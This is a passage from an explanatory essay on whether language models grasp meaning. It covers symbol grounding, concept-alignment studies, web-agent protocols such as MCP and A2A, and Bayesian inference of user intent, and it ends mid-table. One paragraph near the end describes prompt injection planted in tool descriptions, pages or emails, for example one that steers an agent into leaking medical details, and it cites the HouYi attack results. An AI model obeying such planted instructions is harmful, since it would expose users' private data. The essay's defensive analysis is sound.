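The disadvantage is that a person could trace the clown's trip to the post office back to one line in the ontology, but the numbers (4, 1) come with no written definition to inspect. Nobody owns these numbers or can settle a dispute about what they mean.

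Vectors also don't guarantee that an inference is valid. A cosine of 0.47 doesn't determine whether a clown should visit an address, and even a high cosine can mislead. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but they tend to have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences.

A language model can still reason in words, but the wording affects the result. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gave recent models the same problems in formal terms and in scientific language. On the formal versions, Claude Opus 4.8 found the target answer every time, Claude Sonnet 5 found it 92% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each found it 73% of the time. The scientific wording changed the results more for the Claude models than for the GPT models, but the two families differ in too many ways to tell why. An OWL reasoner would draw the same conclusions from both versions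 if their triples had the same structure, because renaming things doesn't affect its inferences.

### Whether text alone can supply meaning

The swapping argument showed that triples do not determine what their names stand for. Cosines have the same limitation, since they relate words only to other words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He argued that at least some symbols must get their meaning through the senses and action, and that others can then build on those. In *Language writ large*, a more recent dialogue with ChatGPT, he holds that language models completely lack this grounding. He suggests that their success may come partly from constraints built into human language that show up in very large amounts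 of text.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, argued in 2020 that no system could learn meaning from form alone. They defined meaning as the relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts impersonating one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person faces an angry bear and asks how to defend themselves with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

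This argument is hard to fault as a claim about reference, for the same reason that adding more triples doesn't stop the swap, but it is much weaker as a prediction about behaviour. The octopus had only two people's messages, while a language model's training text contains plenty about bears and sticks, and models can give sensible advice about both.

One reply is that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, not from reference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this view, called conceptual role theory, to language models in 2022. It works well for "prime number" or "overdue", which have no object to point at. It also fits research on people born with little or no sight, whose colour concepts resemble those of sighted people in many ways. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* found that models organise concepts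 in ways "strikingly similar" to Wikidata. The reply is less convincing for names of particular things. Many front doors could play the same role in a network of concepts, so knowing that role isn't enough for the clown to find Rosa's.

Another reply is that words do need a connection to the world, but the training text already provides one. Putnam, who also made the swapping argument, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a model's words may refer in the same way, since the text it learned from goes back to people who had seen elms. This would answer the swapping argument, because the connection to elms lies in the word's history rather than in the vectors. But a photocopier also reproduces text with the right history, so anyone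 who defends this reply has to explain what else is required to belong to a community of speakers. Referring to elms in this way also wouldn't enable a model to recognise one, just as it didn't enable Putnam to.

The last reply is that many models no longer learn only from text. Some also train on images, and robotics researchers have long tried to connect words with perception and movement. *Learning Actions From Natural Language Instructions Using an ON-World Embodied Cognitive Architecture* describes earlier work of this kind, including attempts to tie the meaning of verbs to motor commands. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who argued only about learning from form, but their conclusion doesn't automatically cover these systems. Images still provide only some of the information that a body does. A photograph shows what a door looks like, but a robot that pushes the door can find out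 that it opens the other way.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a lack of grounding shouldn't disqualify language models in advance as models of the mind, since informed people disagree about the role of grounding in human concepts. It proposes checking whether models do badly on the concepts where grounding ought to matter, which experiments can test without settling what meaning is.

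### Odd one out

In one popular test, people see pictures of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), which uses this data, reports that 12,340 people took part. It also describes running the test on a model by finding the two objects whose vectors are most alike and picking the third as the odd one out.

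Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such judgements from models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Du's team then looked for a short vector for each object that would reproduce the choices. In the method they used, the probability that $i$ and $j$ stay together and $k$ is the odd one out is

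$$p(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

where no vector contains negative numbers and most entries are close to zero. This makes the dimensions easier to interpret. The resulting vectors had 66 dimensions, many with an obvious theme, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". They also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places. Xinhua (2025) adds that models trained on images as well as text matched people's choices better.

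Du and colleagues describe the representations as similar to human ones but not identical. Their vectors summarise the models' choices, so they don't show that the models use the same dimensions internally. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) comes closer to testing this, because it used vectors from inside a model, LLaMA3-70B, to predict people's choices in THINGS. People disagree enough that even an ideal predictor would get only about 68% of the choices right. The model's vectors did worse, though people were judging photographs and the model was trained on text.

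Text seems to carry much of the similarity that people see. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova (2025) had 63 people judge the similarity of 100 photographs of natural scenes and, separately, of 100 captions, and the two sets of judgements converged. But the people who read the captions had seen such scenes all their lives, so this doesn't show that captions would be enough for a learner with no other experience.

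The choice of test also matters. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) made three separate estimates of the distances between concepts, using lists of features, odd-one-out choices and similarity ratings for pairs. The table gives the percentage of the variation in people's distances that the model's distances explained.

| Model's task | People's feature lists | People's odd-one-out choices | People's pair ratings |
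|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Odd-one-out choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

People's concepts had much the same structure whichever task they did. The model's concepts looked very human in its feature lists but quite strange in its pair ratings. It was an early language model, and later ones may be more consistent, but a good match with people on one task is still weak evidence of a match on others.

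More recent work has found agreement between models and people on subtler material. Lepori, Hu and Dasgupta (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found directions in models' vectors that separate possible events from impossible and nonsensical ones. These directions could also predict fine-grained patterns in how people classify such events. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports moderate to high agreement between models and people on figurative sentences, including sarcasm and Gen Z slang, but people consistently agreed more with each other than with the models.

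### Concepts without a body

If grounding matters, models should do worst on concepts that depend on the senses and on movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this on about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). They gave four models the instructions that people had received in two earlier rating studies. Some questions were about emotion or imagery, such as how arousing a flower is. Others were about the senses or movement, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it or by moving the torso.

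The researchers then tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of question | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 had some successes on sensory and motor questions, while the other three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini, had none. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training matched people better on vision, touch and how easy a word is to picture. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of images.

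The result supports Harnad's view that bodily experience contributes something that text mostly leaves out, but it doesn't show that text could never supply it. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings. However, those human ratings came from people, so the improvement still depended on bodily experience.

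Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found a different weakness in language models. They had 20 Mandarin speakers and five models rate 766 words on ten dimensions, including space, causality and emotion. Larger models' ratings generally agreed better with people's, though size explained only about 16% of the variation in how closely a model's overall structure matched a person's. Agreement on emotion and animacy (whether something is alive) didn't improve significantly with size.

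The team also recorded the brain activity of a speaker telling eight stories and of 22 listeners. Ratings from people and from models both helped explain how the listeners' activity followed the speaker's. The largest differences between the two involved animacy, emotion and how social a word is. For software that works for people, these differences are more worrying than a poor sense of what the torso does. However, the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and their ranking by size relied on outside estimates because OpenAI hasn't published the figures.

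### Robins and penguins

A model can sort things into the right categories without capturing which members people find typical. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 40 open models, using data from psychology experiments of the 1970s, including Rosch's. The data covers 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is. Closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude were excluded because the tests need access to a model's vectors.

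For the first test, an algorithm called k-means sorted the items into groups with similar vectors. The researchers scored how well these groups matched the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Static vectors averaged about 0.45, and contextual vectors from the best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large is an older model that learned by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. It scored 0.60 with only 340 million adjustable numbers, and some models 100 times larger did no better.

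The second test compared an item's vector with the vector for its category. If a model's vectors reflect typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The models' rankings matched people's typicality ratings poorly, with a rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word. The layers that sorted items best did even worse on typicality. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared the sets of features that two words activate inside a model and also found good categories but unreliable typicality.

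These tests measure distances between a model's vectors, not its answers. A model could correctly answer that robins are more typical birds than penguins even if those distances don't reflect this. The tests are therefore stronger evidence about how models store categories than about how they use them.

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that models compress information efficiently while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve nuance. They score a way of grouping items by

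$$\mathcal{L} = I(X; C) + \beta D$$

The first term is the number of bits learned about which item it is from knowing an item's group. It is 1 bit for eight items in two groups of four, and 0 for eight items in a single group. $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and $\beta$ sets how much $D$ matters. Lower scores are better, and the groups made from the models' vectors always scored lower than the human categories.

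This comparison favours the models. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so their spread has to be measured using the model's vectors, and k-means is designed to find groups with little spread in those vectors. Human categories would probably look more efficient by a measure based on human perception. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes research that uses such a measure for colour words. It represents the meaning of each colour as a spread of similar colours, with a width based on how well people can tell them apart. By this measure, the colour vocabularies of many languages come close to the best possible compression. The evidence on typicality is more convincing than the claim that people are inefficient.

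### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A person who can define a concept correctly can usually use it too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can't assume the same of language models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, then writes lines that don't follow it. When asked, it recognises that they don't.

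They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant example valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a minimal set for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

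An exam works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and every haiku wrong in the same way. A model's interpretation might fall outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, the set of ways people interpret a concept, so the model could pass the exam and still misapply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades known as Potemkin villages.

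In one test, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The next table shows how the models did on the concepts they had defined correctly. The published score for classification is twice the error rate, so that guessing would score 1.

| Task | Published score | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
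| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling the scores makes them look worse. The post halves all three columns of scores, although Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the classification scores. Its better objection is that the researchers didn't test any people. Students often memorise a definition they can't apply, so the claim that nobody would answer like these models needs evidence. The post's author still doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time. Experts could also reasonably disagree with some of the labels for psychological biases, which behavioural scientists assigned to 40 Reddit posts from a forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

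In a further test, which needed no outside labels, the researchers asked a model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer, did so only about 2% of the time.

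Reasoning models still made mistakes in another test. After a model answered a question correctly, it wrote new questions on the same topic, answered them, and graded its answers. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked its answer wrong. The grades were wrong about a third of the time for o3-mini and about a quarter of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

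All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same tests on 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. In one type of problem, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. On numerical problems, the gap was 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.8 and smaller for GPT-5.1. Both models had large gaps on tasks involving code.

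People also find it easier to recognise a right answer than to list every right answer, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models' concepts are very different from ours. The experiment switched off the models' reasoning, which may have made the gap larger than users would normally see.

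## How today's web agents attempt the semantic web's task

Language models can run errands on the web even though their concepts don't quite match ours. An agent built on one could attempt Lucy's errand today by reading the pages she would have read herself.

| Step | What the 2001 design relied on | What does the work now |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a clinic's page | RDF annotations and an ontology | A model that reads the ordinary text |
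| Finding a service | Formal descriptions in directories like the Yellow Pages | Web search, registries of tools, and files at standard addresses |
| Checking insurance | Signed statements and proofs | A model that reads the insurer's and clinic's pages, or the insurer's own software |
| Booking | A service with a formal description | The website's booking form, or a tool with a partly formal description |
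| Paying | Not part of the story | Card credentials tied to one agent |

Reading web pages has changed the most, since the clinic's office manager no longer has to annotate the opening hours. The agent can often fill in the booking form too. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025), a survey with material up to May 2026, describes "computer-use" agents that work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. These agents need no cooperation from the clinic. Anthropic released one in October 2024, and OpenAI released one for web browsing three months later.

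Insurance is harder. If the clinic's page says it takes most major plans, a model can interpret the sentence, but the sentence doesn't establish that the mother's plan will pay. If the insurer lets agents query its records, an agent can get the answer from those records instead of inferring it from an advert.

Payment depends least on interpretation. In October 2025, Visa announced a protocol that ties card credentials to a particular agent, and the card network enforces limits on spending and merchant type. Mastercard launched its own scheme that year, and Stripe and OpenAI launched one together. Limiting Lucy's agent to medical providers would prevent it from paying other merchants, but it could still pay for the wrong course of physiotherapy.

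### What a tool description contains

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way to connect language models to outside software. Without a shared protocol, connecting $M$ applications to $N$ services takes up to $M \times N$ separate integrations. With one, each application and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of $M + N$ implementations. For 10 applications and 20 services, that is 30 implementations instead of up to 200 integrations.

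A clinic that wanted to accept bookings this way would run an MCP server that offers tools, which are functions a model can use:

1. The agent's software asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and supplies the arguments, the values that the tool needs.
3. The agent's software sends the call to the server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns a result for the model to read.

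Here is an invented booking tool in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies:

```
{
  "name": "book_course",
  "description": "Books a course of physiotherapy. Most insurance accepted.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "sessions":  { "type": "integer", "description": "Number of sessions" },
      "frequency": { "type": "string",  "description": "For example, biweekly" }
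    },
    "required": ["sessions", "frequency"]
  }
}
```

The schema is the formal part. It requires a whole number of sessions and some text for the frequency, so software can reject a call that leaves out the frequency or gives the number of sessions as "several". The three descriptions are ordinary prose, which no program can check in the same way.

The check accepts "biweekly", which has two meanings, and it would also accept "purple". The clinic could fix this by replacing `frequency` with a number called `sessions_per_week`, so that twice a week is 2 and every two weeks is 0.5. But a model would still depend on the English words in that name. The clinic could even use the same schema for a tool that cancels courses instead of booking them, changing only the tool's name and description.

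The specification's weather examples have the same limitation. One tool returns a temperature of 72°F as text. Another returns a number, and only a prose note gives the unit as Celsius. If a server sent 72 in Fahrenheit by mistake, the value would still pass the check.

MCP also lacks the semantic web's globally unique names. A tool's name has to be unique only on its own server, so two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. The agent's software then has to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix. The model infers what each tool does mostly from its description.

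In return, MCP offers a simple form of repair, which the semantic web's layers mostly lacked. A tool can return an error message in words, such as one saying that a departure date is in the past, and the model can correct the date and try again. A server can also pause to request missing information. The clinic's server could check whether "biweekly" means twice a week, if its programmer had anticipated the question.

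### How an agent or a website presents itself

While MCP connects an agent to tools, Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents, so Lucy's agent could negotiate with the clinic's. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Version 1.0 followed in early 2026.

Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard address on its website. Some fields are formal, including the agent's web address, the protocol version and the formats it accepts, while others are prose. The example description in Google Cloud's reference is "Agent that helps users with recipes and cooking." A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, lists one skill, described as "Say hi."

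A2A also tracks each task through a fixed set of states, such as submitted, awaiting input and completed. The clinic's agent could keep an appointment marked "awaiting input" until Pete had checked his calendar. But the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations." This protects business secrets but drops the 2001 idea that one program could ask another for a proof and check it.

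NLWeb, a Microsoft project, makes more use of what survives of the semantic web. A site that runs it accepts questions in ordinary language through a method called `ask` and replies with data in schema.org's vocabulary, which search engines already reward sites for using. According to NLWeb's documentation, every installation also works as an MCP server. A site that has already marked up its products or recipes can reuse that markup, so an agent gets a price in a field called "price" instead of searching the page for it.

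For the physiotherapy clinic, this would help only with facts already on its site, which rarely include available appointment times. Lucy's agent could ask for an appointment outside rush hour and receive only a phone number to call.

Agents also have to find these services. Petrova and colleagues report that a central registry listed more than 3,000 public MCP servers in early 2026. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes a draft standard under which each website would list all its tools and agents in one catalogue file. An agent would still need to know which websites to check, so a directory or search engine would remain useful. Petrova and colleagues think the central registry will eventually fail, as earlier ones did. However, the success of web search engines suggests that a central index can work for the open web if someone has a reason to pay for it.

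### From platform to data to model

Petrova and colleagues argue that the source of meaning has moved twice. In the agent systems of about 1995 to 2005, the platform supplied most of it. A standards body called FIPA defined types of message, such as "request" and "inform", with formal conditions for sending each one. For example, an agent had to believe something before informing another agent of it. The semantic web then put the meaning in the data, using RDF and ontologies. Now the model supplies it by interpreting ordinary language as it runs.

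According to them, each move made agents more adaptable but removed formal guarantees. Nobody can currently prove that a model's interpretation of a tool description matches what the description's author meant.

The earlier move is less clear-cut than this suggests, because Petrova and colleagues' own comparison of protocols lists shared ontologies as a requirement of FIPA's language. FIPA's agents therefore also depended on definitions in data. The later move has better support, since neither MCP nor A2A requires an ontology. The survey also measures how often research papers use each generation's terms. "Semantic web service" peaked in 2008 at about 143 papers per 100,000 in computer science, and "agentic AI" reached about 807 in early 2026. These figures reflect researchers' attention and are weaker evidence of which part of a system makes it work.

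The survey gives two accounts of why the semantic web stalled. Its introduction attributes this to agents that couldn't reason well enough, while a later section describes the main obstacle as "an incentive failure rather than a technical one". The first account fits better, because general-purpose agents didn't appear even when search engines began to reward annotation.

Today's web agents still use some formal parts. Argument types fix the form of a message, signatures identify who published a description, and payment limits restrict what an agent can spend. None of these defines what "physiotherapy" means or when Lucy would want to use the booking tool. A model has to work that out from prose, so the thesis holds for the part of meaning that people found hardest to write down formally.

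Formal description isn't necessarily dying out. A Model Context Protocol proposal lets tool schemas use all the rules in JSON Schema, the language they are written in, and warns that older software may not be able to check all of them. Petrova and colleagues describe data and models as two ends of a spectrum and predict a further move towards "verified contracts", in which publishers would sign tool descriptions and software would check conditions before and after each call. After `book_course` runs, for instance, a program could confirm that the clinic's calendar contains eight new appointments at the right intervals.

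As a test of this prediction, they expect at least half of publicly registered MCP servers to require signed descriptions by 2028. They count signed descriptions in MCP's November 2025 specification as an early sign, but the July 2026 list of fields in a tool definition doesn't include a signature. A2A's cards do have a signature field. Even if signing becomes common, someone still has to write the conditions, and a condition about the clinic's calendar won't mention Pete's drive home unless someone thinks to include it.

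### Comparing ordinary pages with structured interfaces

If models can read ordinary pages, a clinic may wonder whether to offer anything else. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, tested this with shopping. They built four simulated online shops with 4,421 offers and set agents 91 tasks, which involved finding products, comparing prices and checking out. The agents reached the shops in one of four ways:

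- The browsing agent clicked links and filled in forms on ordinary pages.
- The text-search agent queried an index of all four shops that contained only the pages' plain text. It used ready-made functions to buy things.
- The MCP agent used each shop's tools, and every shop had its own function names and data format.
- The NLWeb agent asked questions in ordinary language, and every shop replied in schema.org terms.

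The table averages results for GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. A task counts as complete only if the answer is exactly right, but a partly correct list still earns some credit in the F-measure.

| Agent | Tasks complete | F-measure | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 57% | 0.67 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Text search | 68% | 0.77 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | $0.27 | 62 s |
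| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | $0.10 | 53 s |

Browsing was the least accurate, the slowest and the most expensive. But the best agent overall worked from plain text with all the markup removed, so formal descriptions of the data can't explain most of the improvement. Much of it probably came from skipping navigation, since the browsing agent averaged 23 steps per task. Better search may also explain some of the difference in accuracy, because the browsing agent had to use the shops' own search boxes, while the other three searched by comparing vectors, which allows for varied wording.

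The comparison between MCP and NLWeb comes closer to measuring the value of a shared vocabulary. The shared vocabulary made almost no difference to accuracy. The models could evidently cope with four different data formats, whereas the semantic web needed someone to write down which terms were equivalent. NLWeb cut the average cost by more than half, but the saving depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 processed about a fifth as much text with NLWeb as with MCP, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 processed about the same amount with either.

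Breaking down the F-measure by type of task shows where a better interface helped.

| Type of task | Browsing | Text search | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a specific product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Fill a cart or check out | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Find the cheapest offer | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Meet a vague request | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Vague requests, such as one for compact keyboards "best suited for working with a laptop remotely", are the closest to Lucy's. On these, the browsing agent scored 0.49 with GPT-4.1 and 0.78 with GPT-5, a much larger difference than between any two interfaces in the bottom row. There were only 19 of these tasks, and the ranking of interfaces changed from model to model, so the small differences between interfaces could easily be noise.

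Of the tasks in the experiment, checking out is the most like booking an appointment. Agents using MCP and NLWeb did better on average than agents that browsed, but only GPT-4.1, browsing ordinary pages, completed all 15 checkout tasks. GPT-5 completed just two thirds of them by browsing, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at using web forms.

Steiner and colleagues also examined the mistakes that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made with the three other interfaces. The MCP agents included 330 wrong products in their answers and the NLWeb agents 303, compared with 96 for text search. Many of those products failed the stated requirements or cost too much. They attribute this to poor reasoning about the requirements, which clearly labelled prices don't prevent.

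All four models date from 2025, so the scores and the gaps between interfaces may be different with newer ones. The costs also raise the semantic web's old question of who pays and who gains. A shop pays to build and maintain an MCP server, but the saving of 25 cents per task goes to whoever runs the agent. The shop gains only if agents complete more purchases there. Agents can already browse ordinary pages, so people can use them without waiting for shops to build servers, but this also gives each shop less reason to build one.

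### Careless, self-serving and unverified descriptions

Doctorow's objections to metadata apply to the new descriptions too. Kin Lane, who runs the consultancy API Evangelist, added a section for Agent Cards to a public directory and checked what people had published. Lane reported the result in a July post, *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026). In a related report, API Evangelist counted 65 cards, of which only ten were readable. The format is much simpler than OWL, so complexity alone can't explain such mistakes.

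Sources disagree about how widely organisations use the cards. Petrova and colleagues report that more than 50 organisations had deployed them by early 2026, but warn that press releases from this period can't confirm the pace of adoption. *A2A agent card*, part of an adoption tracker by Lumar, which sells website-analysis tools, lists A2A as available on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's agent platforms. However, Lumar couldn't verify that any company publishes a card on the open web. Most cards are probably inside corporate systems, where a manager can order someone to correct a bad description. specification.website, a guide to web standards, calls a card "overkill" for a static brochure site, which is the kind of site many clinics have.

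NLWeb has progressed even less. Lumar's *NLWeb endpoint* describes it as an early pilot that has no formally numbered release and has had no substantive development since June 2026.

Self-serving tool descriptions are more dangerous than careless ones. A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a provider has a reason to describe its own tool as the most reliable one available. Under MCP, developers should distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes about how it behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. But the same provider also writes the main description, which the model has to read to choose a tool.

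A dishonest description can also contain instructions. A model reads descriptions and instructions as the same kind of text, so an attacker can plant a prompt injection, like those in a few llms.txt files, in a tool description, a web page or an email. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2023 attack framework, HouYi, that worked against 31 of 36 real applications, though those applications used older models. The semantic web didn't have this weakness. A false triple could mislead a reasoner about a clinic's opening hours, but it couldn't be used to instruct the reasoner to send Lucy's medical details to a stranger.

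Signatures help detect forgery, as they did in the 2001 design. A signed card could show that Hartman and Strauss wrote "most insurance accepted", but not that the mother's plan is included. Lucy's agent also relied on ratings from trusted services, but Petrova and colleagues point out that an agent with a bad reputation can start again under a new name. That would be harder for a clinic, because it has a building and a licence to practise.

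## How a machine infers what a person wants from an incomplete request

Even if every clinic described itself accurately, Lucy's agent would still have to work out which appointment the family wants. Her request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several outcomes, only some of which she wants. Probability theory offers a standard way to choose among these outcomes.

### From words to a likely intent

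Abbaschian's formula for listening works for intents as well as meanings. With $i$ for a possible intent, $w$ for the person's words and $c$ for the context, it becomes

$$p(i \mid w, c) \propto p(w \mid i, c)\, p(i \mid c)$$

The first factor on the right is how likely a person with that intent is to use those words, and the second is how likely that intent was before the request.

Lucy's "biweekly" could mean twice a week or every two weeks. If people are equally likely to use the word for either schedule, it doesn't help the agent choose between them, and the agent has to rely on what doctors usually prescribe. To use invented numbers, if doctors prescribe sessions twice a week four times as often as every two weeks, the odds in favor of twice a week are 4 to 1. Lucy then complains about all the driving, which people are six times as likely to do when the sessions are twice a week. Her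 complaint raises the odds to 24 to 1, a probability of 96%.

A language model doesn't carry out this calculation as a separate step. Its training text contains many requests and replies, so its answers can reflect both factors. But a user usually can't see which possible intents factored into an answer or what probability the model gave each one.

### What the speaker could have said instead

The first factor is hard to estimate because it depends on the other words the person could have chosen. The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, derives it by assuming that speakers choose words to be informative, an assumption close to Grice's maxims.

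Suppose the Hill Street clinic has a car park, and the Mill Lane clinic has a car park and a lift. Pete asks for "the one with the car park".

1. A literal listener considers only which clinics the words fit. "Car park" fits both, so each has a probability of 1/2. "Lift" would fit only Mill Lane.
2. A speaker chooses words in proportion to how well they would guide the literal listener. Someone who wants Hill Street can only say "car park". Someone who wants Mill Lane would succeed half the time with "car park" and every time with "lift", so they say "car park" one time in three.
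3. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from this speaker. "Car park" has a probability of 1 if Pete wants Hill Street and 1/3 if he wants Mill Lane. If both clinics were equally likely beforehand, Hill Street is now at 75%.

In symbols, let $t(w, i)$ be 1 if the words are true of $i$ and 0 if they aren't. The literal listener $L_0$, the speaker $S$ and the pragmatic listener $L$ are

$$L_0(i \mid w) \propto t(w, i), \qquad S(w \mid i) \propto L_0(i \mid w)^{\alpha}, \qquad L(i \mid w) \propto S(w \mid i)\, p(i)$$

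The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly speakers prefer informative words. It is 1 in the example, and raising it to 4 would put the probability of Hill Street at 94%. Prior knowledge can still outweigh the words. If Mill Lane started at 90% because Pete's mother can't manage stairs, it would still be more likely than Hill Street, at 75%, with $\alpha$ at 1.

The model assumes that speakers know what matters to them and would mention it, which describes Pete poorly when it comes to rush hour. An agent that expects too much from speakers will treat an oversight as a preference. Suppose 70% of drivers mind rush hour, and the agent expects 80% of those drivers to mention it. When Pete says nothing, the agent lowers the probability that he minds to 32%. If only 10% would actually think to mention it, the probability should have fallen only to 68%.

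### Whether to act or ask

What the agent should do depends on the harm each mistake would cause as well as the probability of each reading. Suppose it has narrowed Pete's request to two readings: he wants the best-rated clinic (A), or he wants one close by, outside rush hour (B). In this example, the invented harm scores are 10 for wrongly acting on A, because the family would be stuck with weeks of bad journeys, 6 for wrongly acting on B, and 1 for asking Pete.

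| Choice | Loss if he wants A | Loss if he wants B | Average loss, B at 0.4 | Average loss, B at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on A | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Act on B | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, the agent should ask Pete. If it can't reach him, it should act on B, even though A is more probable, because wrongly acting on B does less damage than wrongly acting on A. When B's probability falls to 0.05, acting on A loses only 0.5 on average, so asking is no longer worth the bother.

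More generally, if $q$ is the probability of B, asking is best when

$$1 < 10q \quad \text{and} \quad 1 < 6(1 - q)$$

which holds when $q$ is between 0.1 and about 0.83. So the agent should ask unless it is at least 90% sure of A or 83% sure of B.

The calculation holds only if the agent uses the answer correctly. If the agent acts on the opposite reading with probability $e$ after asking, the average loss from asking is $1 + 7.6e$ when B has a probability of 0.4. Asking is then better than acting on B only if $e$ is below about a third.

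### Whether coding agents ask

Programmers' requests are convenient for testing this choice because software can check whether the finished code works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 problem reports from real software projects and used GPT-4o to write a shortened version of each with important details missing. Agents received either version at random and could question a simulated user who had the full report. Their instructions ranged from a neutral note that questions were allowed to a warning that asking was critical to success.

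The table shows how often models asked about a complete report (a needless question) or failed to ask about a shortened one (a missed question).

| Model | Needless, neutral note | Missed, neutral note | Needless, strong warning | Missed, strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
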